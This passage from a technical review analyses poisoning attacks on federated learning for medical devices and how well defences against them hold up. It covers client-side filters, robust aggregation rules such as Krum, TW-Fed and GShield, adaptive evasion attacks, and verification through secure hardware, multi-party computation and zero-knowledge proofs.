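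The calculation also needs clean data, which a defender under attack doesn't have. The researchers therefore present it as a way to compare filters during design, not as a guarantee for a system in use.

Other guarantees can fail too. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the data so that small changes have less effect on the model. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024) cites research in which attackers who knew about such defences could get around them.

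### Splitting the poison across devices

Federated learning lets the attacker choose how to divide the false records among devices. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) warned that even federated sanitisation might not be enough, because adaptive poisoning defeats many filters.

Splitting the poison need not weaken it. Suppose client *i* holds *n*ᵢ records, of which *m*ᵢ are false, and every false record pushes the model by the same amount *δ*. In a single training step, the false records shift the client's update by (*m*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ)·*δ*. FedAvg gives the client a weight of *n*ᵢ/*n*, where *n* is the number of records in the federation, so the client shifts the shared model by

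(*n*ᵢ/*n*)·(*m*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ)·*δ* = (*m*ᵢ/*n*)·*δ*

The sum over all clients is (*m*/*n*)·*δ*, where *m* is the total number of false records. This sum is the same however the attacker divides the false records among clients. For example, if 100 monitors hold 600 beats each and 300 of the 60,000 beats are false, the effect is the same whether one monitor holds all 300, which is half its data, or every monitor holds three.

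Real clients take many training steps per round, so this is only an approximation. In *SoK*'s ECG experiment, spreading a similar amount of poison across half the clients instead of a fifth did seem to weaken the backdoor.

Splitting records among clients hides poison from some filters more than from others. It should help the attacker against filters that look for groups. GraCeFul missed far more poison once the records were split among ten clients, although nobody had designed that poison to evade it.

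Splitting the false beats could make them easier to detect with a filter that measures the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour. Three false beats are too few to give each other five close neighbours, so they look abnormal unless they are also close to genuine beats. Splitting makes little direct difference to a filter that measures only each beat's distance from a class average.

The attacker could instead concentrate the poison on one device to take over its filter. Reaching 30% poison on a monitor with 600 genuine beats takes only 180 false ones, equal to 0.3% of the genuine beats in the whole federation. Koh and colleagues consider 30% unrealistic for a large central dataset, but someone who can send invented readings to a wearable might manage it on one monitor. That monitor has only about 1% of the weight in the shared model, so an attacker would need to do the same to many monitors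 to cause much damage.

Either way, the attacker needs wide access, such as a flaw in a popular device or a position at a labelling desk.

### Learning the filter from the shared model

An attacker who controls one client receives the shared model whenever the server selects that client for training. If the filter relies on the model's features or losses, the attacker can use the model to estimate which false records would pass. The attacker could then plant such records on other devices, whose software is uncompromised.

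Chen and colleagues' clustering filter is exposed in this way because it uses the early layers of a shared network. Some designs reveal more. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* describes FedDiv, which trains a filter for wrong labels across the clients and exchanges it much like the main model. A compromised client would therefore get a copy of the filter itself.

Wehbi and colleagues' mixture model is less exposed because it works on each client's raw images and needs no trained network. But the method and its separation threshold are public, and an attacker who supplies some of a client's images knows part of the data the filter will examine.

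The shared model doesn't directly give an attacker the genuine records on other devices, which is probably the best reason to expect weaker attacks in a federation than in Koh and colleagues' experiments. Each wearer's heartbeats have their own averages, so a false beat that looks normal on one monitor may stand out on another. It is unclear how much this protects patients in practice, because an attacker might find one type of false beat that passes on most monitors, or might have recordings from the particular patient they want to harm.

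### Testing a filter against an informed attacker

Koh and colleagues conclude that developers should test filters against attackers who specifically aim to evade them. For a federated filter, a demanding test would

- give the attacker the filter's method and thresholds, and the shared model as one client receives it;
- let the attacker choose how to divide the false records among devices;
- add the false records before the filter calculates any averages or clusters;
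- allow only false records that a real device or labeller could produce;
- include attacks that trick the filter into deleting useful genuine records, which Koh and colleagues left out of their own experiments.

The developers would then report the worst result alongside the result of the same attack without the filter. Repeating the test with less informed attackers would show how much the protection depends on secrecy.

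Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wehbi and colleagues appear to have run a test of this kind. Chen and colleagues increased the share of adversarial clients, which tested the filter against more poison but not against better-disguised poison. They also assume that poisoned data often fall outside the expected range of inputs, but an adaptive attacker would try to keep them within it.

A more basic weakness is that their majority vote removes a record only if its label differs from most of the labels in its cluster. The subtly altered photographs that Yang and colleagues studied had plausible labels, so each would probably fall into a cluster with the same label and pass the vote.

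Wehbi and colleagues didn't test their filter on poison disguised to evade it. They rely on earlier research in which poisoned records had distinctive features. They criticise several other defences for struggling with attackers who imitate honest behaviour, but their own filter could have the same problem.

It is unclear whether anyone tested a filter for federated records against a fully adaptive attacker in 2025 or 2026. *ProtegoFed* reports a partial test, in which malicious clients sent the server misleading centres. This attacked the filter's shared reference point rather than disguising the records themselves.

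Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's architecture, the training procedure and the filter, but they argue that even this attacker would struggle. To make the model misclassify a chosen image, a false record has to affect training much as that image would if it had the attacker's label. This moves the record's gradient away from those of the rest of its class, where the filter can detect it. If they are right, making a record less suspicious also makes it less harmful. But the main attacks in their tests came from papers published before the filter, so they were not designed to evade it.

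## Screening updates at the server

Local filters don't stop compromised clients, so the server also has to screen the updates it receives. Most screening methods look for updates that differ from the rest, on the assumption that most clients are honest. Researchers call a client "Byzantine" if it may send anything, whether because of an attack or a fault.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose five clients send updates for a single parameter: 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.3 and 6.0. The first four are honest and average 1.075. The plain average of all five is 2.06, so one bad update nearly doubles the change to the parameter.

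The median is the middle value, 1.1. For the trimmed mean, the server drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, which gives (1.0 + 1.1 + 1.3)/3, or about 1.13. Real updates contain thousands of numbers, and the server applies either rule to each parameter separately, which is why the first is called the "coordinate-wise median". *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives the general form of the trimmed mean, which drops a fraction *β* of the values at each end. Here *β* is 0.2.

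The trimmed mean limits an attacker's influence but does not remove it. Whether the fifth client sends 1.3 or six million, the result is still about 1.13. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses how large the remaining error can be. For the trimmed mean it grows roughly in line with

*α*/√*n* + 1/√(*n*·*m*)

where *α* is the attackers' share of the clients, *n* the number of records per client and *m* the number of clients. Recruiting more clients shrinks only the second term, so it doesn't reduce the attackers' effect if their share stays the same. Giving every client 100 times as many records would cut both terms to a tenth. This favours large hospitals over monitors with a few hundred labelled beats. The median has an additional error term of 1/*n* but needs weaker assumptions. The analysis assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, which is rarely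 true in medicine.

Krum picks one client's whole update. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), which introduced it, gives client *i* the score

*s*(*i*) = the sum of ‖*V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ‖² over the *n* − *f* − 2 updates *V*ⱼ closest to *V*ᵢ

where *n* is now the number of clients and *f* the number of attackers the server assumes. The update with the lowest score becomes the shared update. With five clients and one assumed attacker, each score uses the two closest updates.

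| Update | Squared distances to the two closest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 6.0 | 22.09 + 24.01 | 46.10 |

Krum picks 1.0. It ignores the more distant updates because two attackers could otherwise cooperate to defeat the rule. One would send an extreme update to drag the average far away, and the other would send that average. The second attacker's update would then have the smallest total squared distance to all the others, so the server would choose it.

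### How many attackers Krum can handle

Krum requires *n* to be at least 2*f* + 3. Five clients therefore allow for one attacker, ten for three and twenty for eight.

Its proof also requires the honest updates to agree closely. As *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) restates the condition, the squared length of the average honest update has to exceed the variance of the honest updates multiplied by

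2·(*n* − *f* + (*f*·(*n* − *f* − 2) + *f*²·(*n* − *f* − 1))/(*n* − 2*f* − 2))

With 16 clients and four attackers, Krum's guarantee holds only if a typical honest update differs from the average by no more than about a tenth of the average's length (1/√96). Updates from clients with different patients would seldom be this similar. Krum may still work when they differ more, but the guarantee no longer applies.

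The server also has to guess *f*, and random client selection makes this harder. *An Adaptive Model Filtering Algorithm Based on Grubbs Test in Federated Learning* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a federation in which 30% of clients are malicious and the server picks ten per round. The expected number of attackers is three, but in a large federation about 35% of rounds would include four or more, and ten clients are too few for Krum to handle four attackers.

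Krum also discards everything the other clients learned. Multi-Krum reduces this waste by averaging several of the best-scoring updates. Practitioners often preferred it because it performed better, but nobody had proved it was robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) published a proof in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Their bounds on its error are never worse than those for Krum and are better in realistic conditions.

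### Looking for groups and copies

AUROR sorts the updates into two groups and treats the larger one as honest. In the example, it would separate 6.0 from the rest and average the other four to get 1.075, the average of the honest updates. Shen, Tople and Saxena, who developed it, report that accuracy fell by only 3% when 30% of users were adversarial. They also claim that an attacker who evades detection can do only limited harm.

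If the server always splits updates into two groups, it can reject honest updates even when there is no attack. For example, it might put 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in one group and reject 1.3. If attackers outnumber honest clients, their group is the larger one, so the server rejects the honest updates.

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduces FoolsGold, a method that looks for clients whose updates are too similar. It is based on the idea that Sybils run by one attacker share a goal, so their updates should point the same way over time, even if they differ in any one round.

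1. The server adds up each client's past updates.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of totals, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
3. It reduces each client's weight according to its highest similarity to any other client.

In a model with two parameters, FoolsGold gives two Sybils with update totals of (3, 4) and (6, 8) a similarity of 1, so both lose their weight even though one total is twice as long. An honest client with a total of (4, −3) is at right angles to both and keeps its weight. But if another honest client has a total of (5, −4), their similarity is over 0.99, and FoolsGold penalises both almost as heavily as the Sybils. Monitors on people with similar healthy hearts could easily produce totals this similar. FoolsGold includes a "pardoning" step for honest clients that happen to resemble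 Sybils, but it would not obviously help honest clients that resemble each other.

FoolsGold detects attackers by the similarity of their updates, so it cannot detect one acting alone. The FoolsGold paper therefore recommends combining it with a method that detects a limited number of attackers. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that FoolsGold also scales poorly to large networks. The server has to store every client's history and compare every pair, which means 4,950 comparisons for 100 clients and about 50 million for 10,000.

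### Comparing updates with trusted data

If the server has some clean records, it doesn't have to rely on an honest majority of clients. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to use these records. In FLTrust, the server computes an update from its own data and measures how closely each client's update matches it in direction. In Zeno, the server detects attackers by comparing the loss on its data.

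*FLIFRA*, by Anley, Genovese and colleagues, tested a related method called WeiDetect, which filters updates using a trusted validation set, on network traffic from smart devices (the BoT-IoT dataset). As the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 40%, WeiDetect's F1 score fell only from 91.2 to 90.4, while that of FedAvg, which has no defence, fell from 92.0 to 82.7. Filtering with trusted data therefore helped a great deal against heavy poisoning, but was slightly worse than no defence when 10% of clients were malicious.

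*SpyShield* (Elgharieb, Alexan and colleagues, 2025) considers it unrealistic to expect the server to have clean data. A medical federation may be able to get such data more easily than most, since public collections such as MIT-BIH already contain labelled heartbeats. But MIT-BIH covers too few people to represent every wearer, and a server that relied on it might reject good updates from unusual patients.

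In SpyShield, clients test each other's models. Each client's model is mixed with a few others to protect privacy, and other clients measure the mixture's accuracy on their own data. The server drops every client whose average result falls below the median, so it excludes about half of them even when all are honest. Elgharieb and colleagues compared four versions of SpyShield with five standard rules on images of clothing. At least one version performed best in each of the nine settings, but the server's operator couldn't know in advance which one would.

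Zhang and colleagues' own method relies on a few clients that the server's operator knows to be honest, not on clean records. A federation could use hospitals whose equipment and staff it has checked, though their patients would have to be reasonably typical.

### TW-Fed

AL-Mashakbah and colleagues' TW-Fed, published in August 2026, is a screening method for medical device networks. Each gateway has a trust score, which the server updates every round:

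*τ*′ = 0.9·*τ* + 0.1·*S*(12·(*s* − 0.10))

Here *τ* is the old score and *s* is the cosine similarity between the gateway's compressed update and the median of all the compressed updates. *S* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A gateway's weight in the average is its trust score multiplied by its number of records.

If a malicious gateway starts with a trust of 0.5 and its similarity is always −0.3, its trust falls to about 0.15 after 12 rounds. This fits the experiments, in which malicious gateways typically dropped below 0.15 within 12 to 18 rounds. Until then, the attacker has some influence.

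The tests used CICIoMT2024, a collection of network traffic from medical devices. The model had to classify traffic as normal or as one of three kinds of attack. Malicious gateways relabelled all their attack traffic as normal. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the four classes.

| Malicious gateways | FedAvg | Krum | TW-Fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.62 | 94.58 | 97.01 |
| 30% | 74.96 | 88.54 | 95.88 |
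| 50% | 50.20 | 80.95 | 90.27 |

The last row is not a fair test of Krum. Sixteen gateways took part in each round and eight sent poisoned updates, but Krum can tolerate at most six out of 16 and was configured for four. TW-Fed's result in this row is also hard to explain, because the median of eight honest and eight poisoned updates is not a reliable reference.

FedAvg's accuracy in that row was only 61.80%. A model that labelled all traffic normal would have scored 80%, because 80% of the test traffic was normal, so the label flips alone don't explain the result. AL-Mashakbah and colleagues report that FedAvg's training already diverged with 30% of gateways malicious, so unstable training may be part of the reason.

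In a backdoor test with 30% of gateways malicious, the attack success rate was 91.5% under FedAvg, 21.3% under Krum and 6.8% under TW-Fed.

All these results depend on malicious gateways reducing the weight of their own updates. To keep updates private, each gateway multiplies its own update by its trust score before masking it. AL-Mashakbah and colleagues acknowledge that the server can't verify this weighting. A compromised gateway could therefore use a score of 1 every time, but neither of their two attacks exploits this.

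### GShield

Sameera and colleagues' GShield, from December 2025, learns what honest updates look like before it rejects any. During the first 5 to 15 "safe rounds", the server compares the last-layer gradients that clients send, splits the clients into two groups and keeps the denser one. It records the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the similarities in that group. After that, it accepts an update only if its similarity is within a set number of standard deviations of *μ*. With a mean of 0.80, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a limit of two, it would accept similarities from 0.70 to 0.90.

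Sameera and colleagues tested GShield with 50 clients on two datasets of network traffic and two of images (clothing and handwritten digits). The attackers relabelled one class as another. The next table covers one of the traffic datasets, CIC-Darknet2020, with five safe rounds. It shows the percentage of records from the attacked class that the model still recognised.

| Malicious clients | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | GShield |
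|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36.1 | 14.6 | 35.3 | 79.5 |
| 10% | 60.2 | 76.0 | 79.9 | 88.4 |
| 25% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 76.8 |

The paper's headline improvement of 43% to 65% matches the percentage-point gaps in the first row if FLAME, another defence in the comparison, is included. Using that row favours GShield, because the other methods did much better against twice as many attackers. With 10% of clients malicious, GShield's lead over the median was only about eight points. On the clothing images, with 25% malicious, the model recognised 92.3% of the attacked class with GShield, compared with 88.8% with the best of the other methods.

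GShield assumes that nobody attacks during the safe rounds, and in the experiments, attacks began only after those rounds. In a hospital, the records could contain false labels before training begins, and GShield would then learn to treat poisoned updates as normal.

A baseline from early training may also go out of date. In a test on handwritten digits, Yao and colleagues found that honest updates became less alike as the model improved, while malicious ones became more alike. If the same happens with heart data, GShield might reject more honest clients later in training.

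### Updates designed to pass

An attacker who controls a client's software can craft an update to pass the server's rule. In the "A Little Is Enough" attack, malicious clients calculate the mean and standard deviation of their own updates for each parameter, then send the mean plus a small multiple of the standard deviation. In the original example, the honest updates have a mean of 1.075 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. An attacker who knew these figures could send 1.22, which lies between two honest values. The attacker can make a small shift like this in every parameter.

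In a mimic attack, malicious clients copy an honest but unusual update. Suppose five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and two attackers both send 1.3. Seven clients are enough for Krum to handle two attackers. Krum scores each update by adding its squared distances to the three closest other updates, and picks the update with the lowest score. The three updates at 1.3 each score 0 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, the lowest, so Krum picks 1.3 although the honest average is 1.1. The median rises from 1.1 to 1.2. A search for outliers would find nothing because every update is within the honest range.

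*FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) tested a two-layer defence against attacks of this kind. In the first layer, the server rounds each number in an update to one of 45 levels, to emphasise consistent differences between clients. It then groups the clients by cosine similarity and, if it finds more than one group, splits the clients into two groups and removes the smaller one. The second layer combines the remaining updates by using a Fourier transform to estimate the most common value of each parameter.

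The tests used handwritten characters and 50 clients. In the min-max attack, the malicious clients push their updates as far in a harmful direction as they can without making them stand out from the others. The table shows the percentage of clients that the first layer classified correctly as honest or malicious, and the final model's accuracy with and without the second layer.

| Attack and share of malicious clients | Clients classified correctly | Accuracy, first layer and plain average | Accuracy, both layers |
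|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76–82 | 83.6–84.4 | 83.2–83.6 |
| Label flipping, 40% | 100 | 84.9 | 83.9 |
| Min-max, 10% | 72.6 | 80.9 | 83.3 |
| Mimic, 10% | 94.2 | 77.5 | 83.6 |
| Mimic, 40% | 82.2 | 59.2 | 81.5 |

The first layer identified every client that flipped labels. But when 10% of clients used a min-max attack, it classified only 72.6% of clients correctly, whereas flagging no clients would have been about 90% accurate. The second layer limited the damage and helped most against mimic attacks. But its accuracy without the first layer fell to 78% under three of the attacks as the number of malicious clients grew.

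Rounding the updates helped against min-max attacks but made mimic attacks harder to detect. Without rounding, the first layer caught every mimic. Mármol Campos and colleagues assume that attackers don't know how the server combines updates, but an attacker who did know would have good reason to choose a mimic attack.

Attackers can also send honest updates for a while to earn trust. Zhang and colleagues design their method for clients that switch between honest and poisoned updates. By TW-Fed's formula, a gateway that alternates between similarities of 0.5 and −0.3 would settle at a trust of about 0.53 just before each poisoned update, and would keep roughly half its normal influence indefinitely.

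### Honest hospitals that look like attackers

Three general hospitals and two heart clinics train a shared model, and one parameter matters only for a rare arrhythmia that the clinics treat. The hospitals send updates of 0 for it, and the clinics send 0.8 and 0.9. The plain average is 0.34 and the trimmed mean is about 0.27, but the median and Krum both give 0, so under either rule the model learns nothing from the clinics about that parameter.

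Reputation scores can make the exclusion last. In TW-Fed, a hospital whose updates always have a similarity of 0 to the median ends up with a trust score of about 0.23, while one with a similarity of 0.5 reaches 0.99. Anley and colleagues' server is stricter because it scores each client by its distance from the median relative to the farthest client. The farthest client therefore always scores 0 for that round, even if nobody is attacking.

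Measured losses in performance have been smaller than these examples might suggest. In TW-Fed's tests without attackers, Krum's F1 score on the most uneven data was 93.10, compared with 92.40 for FedAvg. FLAegis flagged between 18% and 24% of clients when all were honest, yet its accuracy was only about one point below plain FedAvg's. However, Krum lost 4.9 points of F1 in TW-Fed's backdoor test, which AL-Mashakbah and colleagues attribute to Krum rejecting honest but unusual updates.

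Neither test is a good guide to how screening would work on patient data. TW-Fed was tested on network traffic, and FLAegis on handwriting in which the average client had 47 of the 62 characters. Excluding the only hospital that treats a disease would matter much more than excluding one writer whose characters other clients also have.

The clinical evidence on these rules comes from Chen and colleagues' study of chest X-rays, in which fewer attacks succeeded against Krum than against FoolsGold or AUROR. The study doesn't report accuracy for each hospital, so it can't show whether any of the rules treated unusual patients unfairly.

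### When every client holds a little poison

If the same poison reaches every client and raises each update by 0.2, the median, the trimmed mean and the update Krum selects all rise by 0.2, as the plain average does. This is why Krum hardly helped in *ProtegoFed*'s tests with poison on every client.

Trusted data comes from outside the federation, so it could reveal some shared errors, such as flipped labels. It would probably miss a shared backdoor.

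### Combining local filters with server screening

Anley and colleagues measured what a local filter adds to server screening. Their filter is an isolation forest, which splits a client's records at random again and again until each record is alone. Unusual records need fewer splits. If *h* is the average number of splits a record needs and *c* the typical number, its score is

2^(−*h*/*c*)

If *c* is 10, a typical record scores 0.5 and one that needs only four splits scores about 0.76. The client removes a fixed share of its records, those with the highest scores, and trains on the rest. The server then weights each client by its reputation.

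The tests used three network traffic datasets. The table shows F1 scores for the server's reputation system alone and with the local filter.

| Traffic data | Malicious clients | Reputation alone | With local filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2018 | 10% | 97.0 | 98.1 |
| CIC-IDS2018 | 40% | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| BoT-IoT | 10% | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| BoT-IoT | 40% | 89.4 | 92.9 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 10% | 95.9 | 96.9 |
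| UNSW-NB15 | 40% | 89.9 | 92.9 |

The local filter added about one point when 10% of clients were malicious and about three when 40% were. These modest gains appear in every row. On UNSW-NB15 with 40% of clients malicious, WeiDetect scored 93.3, slightly better than the combination, so a trusted dataset may sometimes help as much as a second layer.

Anley and colleagues assume that attackers fully control the malicious clients, but every client in their design runs the filter, so the gain applies only to malicious data providers.

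*ProtegoFed* provides better evidence for using both layers because it tested malicious clients that skipped the filter. Filtering alone didn't stop the backdoor, but adding server screening did. However, the experiment used language models, and the malicious clients did not craft their updates to evade that screening.

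## Checking that devices ran the filter, without exposing patient data

A compromised monitor can skip its filter and report that the filter ran. The server could look for signs of this in the monitor's records or its update, but hiding more of that data to protect patients leaves the server with less evidence to check.

### How secure aggregation hides a bad update

A common version of secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

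Suppose monitors A, B and C have updates of +0.10, +0.04 and −0.20 for one parameter. A and B share a mask of 0.70, A and C share one of −0.30, and B and C share one of 0.45. The first monitor in each pair adds the mask.

| Monitor | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.10 | +0.70 − 0.30 | +0.50 |
| B | +0.04 | −0.70 + 0.45 | −0.21 |
| C | −0.20 | +0.30 − 0.45 | −0.35 |
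| Sum | −0.06 | 0 | −0.06 |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and the server gets the correct sum. To use FedAvg's weights, each client multiplies its update by its number of records before masking it. Real systems use large whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so a masked value could correspond to any update.

The server can no longer compare the monitors' updates. Krum uses the distance between A's and B's updates, which is 0.06, but the masked values are 0.71 apart, and different masks would give a different distance. The median of the masked values is −0.21, while the true median is +0.04. If C were compromised and sent −20 instead of −0.20, the sum would be −19.86. The server might detect that something was wrong, but it couldn't tell which monitor had sent the bad value.

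A filter on the client still works because it runs before the masking, but the server has to trust that the client ran it. Three technologies can reduce how much the server and the clients have to accept without verification.

| Technology | What it provides | Whom the participants have to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | Evidence that a particular program ran on a genuine chip | The chip's manufacturer | Suitable hardware on each machine that has to give evidence |
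| Multi-party computation | A screening result, without revealing the updates | Several computers, of which only a few may collude | Extra computers and communication |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Evidence that somebody applied a stated rule to data they had committed to | The cryptography, and whoever keeps the list of commitments | Long calculations and large proofs |

### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is part of a processor that runs a program in isolation, so even the device's operating system cannot read or change it. When the program loads, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This is called attestation. The server compares the fingerprint with that of the approved filter, and if an attacker has changed even one threshold, the two won't match.

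Wehbi and colleagues assume that clients running their FL-PBM filter have this kind of hardware. The hardware can also protect the server's computation. Clients encrypt their updates so that only the protected program can read them, and the program then runs Krum or another rule as usual, without the server's operator seeing the updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called SEAR that uses a trusted execution environment to combine privacy with screening.

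If a device attests only to the filter, an attacker could let the filter run and then train the model on the records it rejected. To prevent this, the training also has to run in the protected environment, which then signs the update. The environment needs enough memory for the records and the model, which may rule out the smallest wearables.

Even then, attestation shows only which program ran, so a device could pass the check while filtering false data. For example, a fully protected filter in the Frontier X2 heart monitor's phone app would still have processed an impostor's invented heart rates. On a bedside monitor, unprotected firmware could alter the trace before it reached the filter. A sensor that signed its own readings would help, but the signature wouldn't show whether the patient had put the sensor on somebody else.

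Attestation therefore limits a compromised client to roughly what a malicious data provider could do, and filters are meant to stop malicious data providers. But someone who extracts the signing key from a chip can falsely attest that the filter ran.

### Screening updates that stay hidden

In multi-party computation, a device splits each secret number into random-looking shares and sends them to different computers, or nodes, which calculate with the shares. One method, Shamir's secret sharing, uses the number as the value of a line or curve at *x* = 0. To share the number 5 among three nodes, a device picks a random slope, say 3, and sends each node one value of 5 + 3*x*. The values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3 are 8, 11 and 14. One value reveals nothing about the secret, because a line through it could have any value at *x* = 0, but any two values are enough to work out the line and recover the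 5.

If another device shares the number 2 as 3, 4 and 5, each node can add its two shares. The results, 11, 15 and 19, lie on the line 7 + 4*x* and reveal only the sum, 7. Multiplying the shares gives 24, 44 and 70, which lie on the curve 10 + 11*x* + 3*x*², so all three nodes are needed to recover the product, 10.

An early healthcare design used multi-party computation to test whole models. *Blockchain-based Federated Learning with SMPC Model Verification Against Poisoning Attack* (Kalapaaking, Khalil and Yi, 2023) simulated ten hospitals that trained an image classifier with about 11 million parameters. A cloud provider held clean test images and ran each hospital's model on them without seeing the model. The provider rejected any model whose results fell below a threshold. The design also needs a trusted third party to supply random numbers for the multi-party computation.

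When half the hospitals flipped labels, the shared model lost up to 22 percentage points of accuracy on retinal scans and up to 26 on kidney cells. Rejecting the poisoned models restored accuracy. The hidden test took about 200 seconds longer than an ordinary one. However, the poisoned models were easy to recognise because their own accuracy had fallen to around 30%. A model with a backdoor could still pass the hidden test, as it could pass other tests on clean data.

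*Privacy-Preserving Poisoning-Resistant Blockchain-Based Federated Learning for Data Sharing* (2025) describes PPBFL, a framework for exchanging medical data that compares updates instead of testing models.

1. Each device rescales its gradient to a length of 1 and sends shares of it to a group of edge nodes, which are computers near the devices.
2. The nodes use the shares to calculate how closely each gradient matches the direction of the sum of all the gradients.
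3. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, combines the results and publishes a similarity score for each device.
4. The nodes give gradients with negative scores a weight of zero and weight the others by their scores. The contract then reconstructs only the weighted average.

With the standard settings of ten nodes and a threshold of four, three nodes could collude without learning anyone's gradient. The paper claims that the system still works if six nodes drop out. This is true for addition, but the similarity calculation, as written, multiplies shares. Multiplying two curves of degree three gives one of degree six, which takes seven nodes to recover, so only three could drop out. The nodes could avoid this by using a more complex multiplication method that the paper describes.

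The tests involved ten devices with equal amounts of similar data, either bowel tissue images or retinal scans. Even when half the devices were malicious, the model was about as accurate as one that hadn't been attacked. But one of the attacks was a backdoor that used white stripes on the scans, and accuracy alone can't show whether it worked. Mobile phones stood in for medical devices in the experiments. Each phone's workload stayed about the same as more devices joined, whereas in an older secure aggregation protocol it grew with the square of the number of devices.

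PPBFL has a possible weakness in step 1. Its cryptographic checks confirm that a device's shares belong together, but not that the gradient has a length of 1. If a compromised device skipped the rescaling and shared a gradient 100 times too long, that gradient would dominate the sum, and the honest devices' gradients would appear to point the wrong way.

### Proving that the server followed the rule

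A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. In September 2026, Lesaignoux and colleagues used such proofs to let clients or outside auditors check a server's screening. Their method simplifies the two-layer defence FLAegis because proving steps such as sorting takes a lot of computation.

It starts with commitments. To commit to a number *w*, a client picks a random number *o* and publishes

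*C* = *w*·*G* + *o*·*H*

where *G* and *H* are public points on an elliptic curve. The result hides *w* but also prevents the client from changing it later. Commitments can be added. If one client commits to 3 with *o* = 7 and another to 4 with *o* = 2, the total is 7·*G* + 9·*H*, a commitment to 7. Anyone can therefore calculate a commitment to the sum of the updates without knowing any of them.

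In each round, every client publishes commitments to its rescaled update and sends the update itself to the server. The server measures the cosine similarity between each update and the sum, rejects updates below a public threshold and averages the rest. It then publishes proofs that it followed these steps correctly and left no client out. An optional proof shows that each client rescaled its update properly, which PPBFL's commitments don't show.

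Cosine similarity involves square roots, which are awkward to prove, so the method squares both sides of the test. If *u* is the update, *s* the sum and *t* the threshold, the server proves that

(*u*·*s*)² ≥ *t*²·‖*u*‖²·‖*s*‖² and *u*·*s* ≥ 0

The second condition is necessary because squaring removes the sign. With a threshold of 0.90, an update with a similarity of −0.95 would pass the first condition, since its square (0.9025) is more than the squared threshold (0.81), even though the update points almost exactly the wrong way.

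Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the method against six attacks, using handwriting, tweets and artificial data. On average, its accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower than that of FedAvg without an attack. The loss was 1.8 points for FLAegis, 2.8 for the median and 4.1 for Krum, so making the screening provable reduced accuracy only slightly. On the handwriting data, the method classified every client correctly under five of the attacks. Under the sixth, min-sum, it classified about 91% of clients correctly when 10% were malicious and 81% when 40% were.

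The proofs took minutes to produce and check, and occupied hundreds of megabytes. Both time and size grow with the number of clients multiplied by the number of parameters. The timing tests used a 224-bit group and 23 bits of numerical precision. These settings limit that product to about 740,000 under the paper's rule for avoiding overflow, so ten hospitals could train a model of at most about 74,000 parameters. The classifier that Kalapaaking and colleagues used was roughly 150 times as large. A larger group would raise the limit but wouldn't make the proofs smaller.

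The server still sees every update, because Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately left secure aggregation for later work. Their proofs show that the server followed its rule, but not that the rule was fair. A heart clinic with unusual patients might fall below the threshold in every round, and the proof would confirm that the server had rejected it correctly. The clinic wouldn't find out, because the method hides rejections from everyone except the server, partly to avoid helping attackers adjust their updates.

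These proofs also do not show that a device ran its filter. A device could commit to its records and prove that it had removed the right ones, but it would also have to prove that it trained only on the rest. A monitor that trains for five passes over 580 beats processes 2,900 beats, and each one uses nearly every parameter at least twice. The server's proof needs only a few multiplications per parameter for each client. A proof of training would therefore be far larger, so protected hardware is the more realistic way to check a device.

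### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain is a list of records that many computers copy. Each block of records contains a fingerprint (hash) of the previous block, so nobody can change an old entry without being detected. A blockchain works well for storing commitments, but it can't verify that the data behind them are true.

*A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* (Alruwaili and Moulahi, March 2026) describes an e-health framework in which an ordinary server receives and screens the updates, while a blockchain stores only their fingerprints and a trust score for each client. An auditor can then detect whether somebody altered an update after submission, dropped one, reused one from an earlier round or restored an old version of the log. This is useful against a hostile server, but a poisoned update also has a valid fingerprint, so only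 the screening protects against poisoning.

The reported results are hard to rely on. The experiment used 569 breast tumour records, which left about 40 training records for each of ten simulated clients. Under label flipping, the defence reportedly raised accuracy from 82% to 92.8% and reduced the attack success rate from 48% to 12%. However, the paper states that the attack success rates without a defence "were adjusted to scientifically realistic values", and it describes its detection scores as "expected". It also gives the blockchain's cost as both $0.05 and $1.51 per round, but its figure of $15.11 for four transactions implies a cost of about $3.78 for the one transaction the design requires per round.

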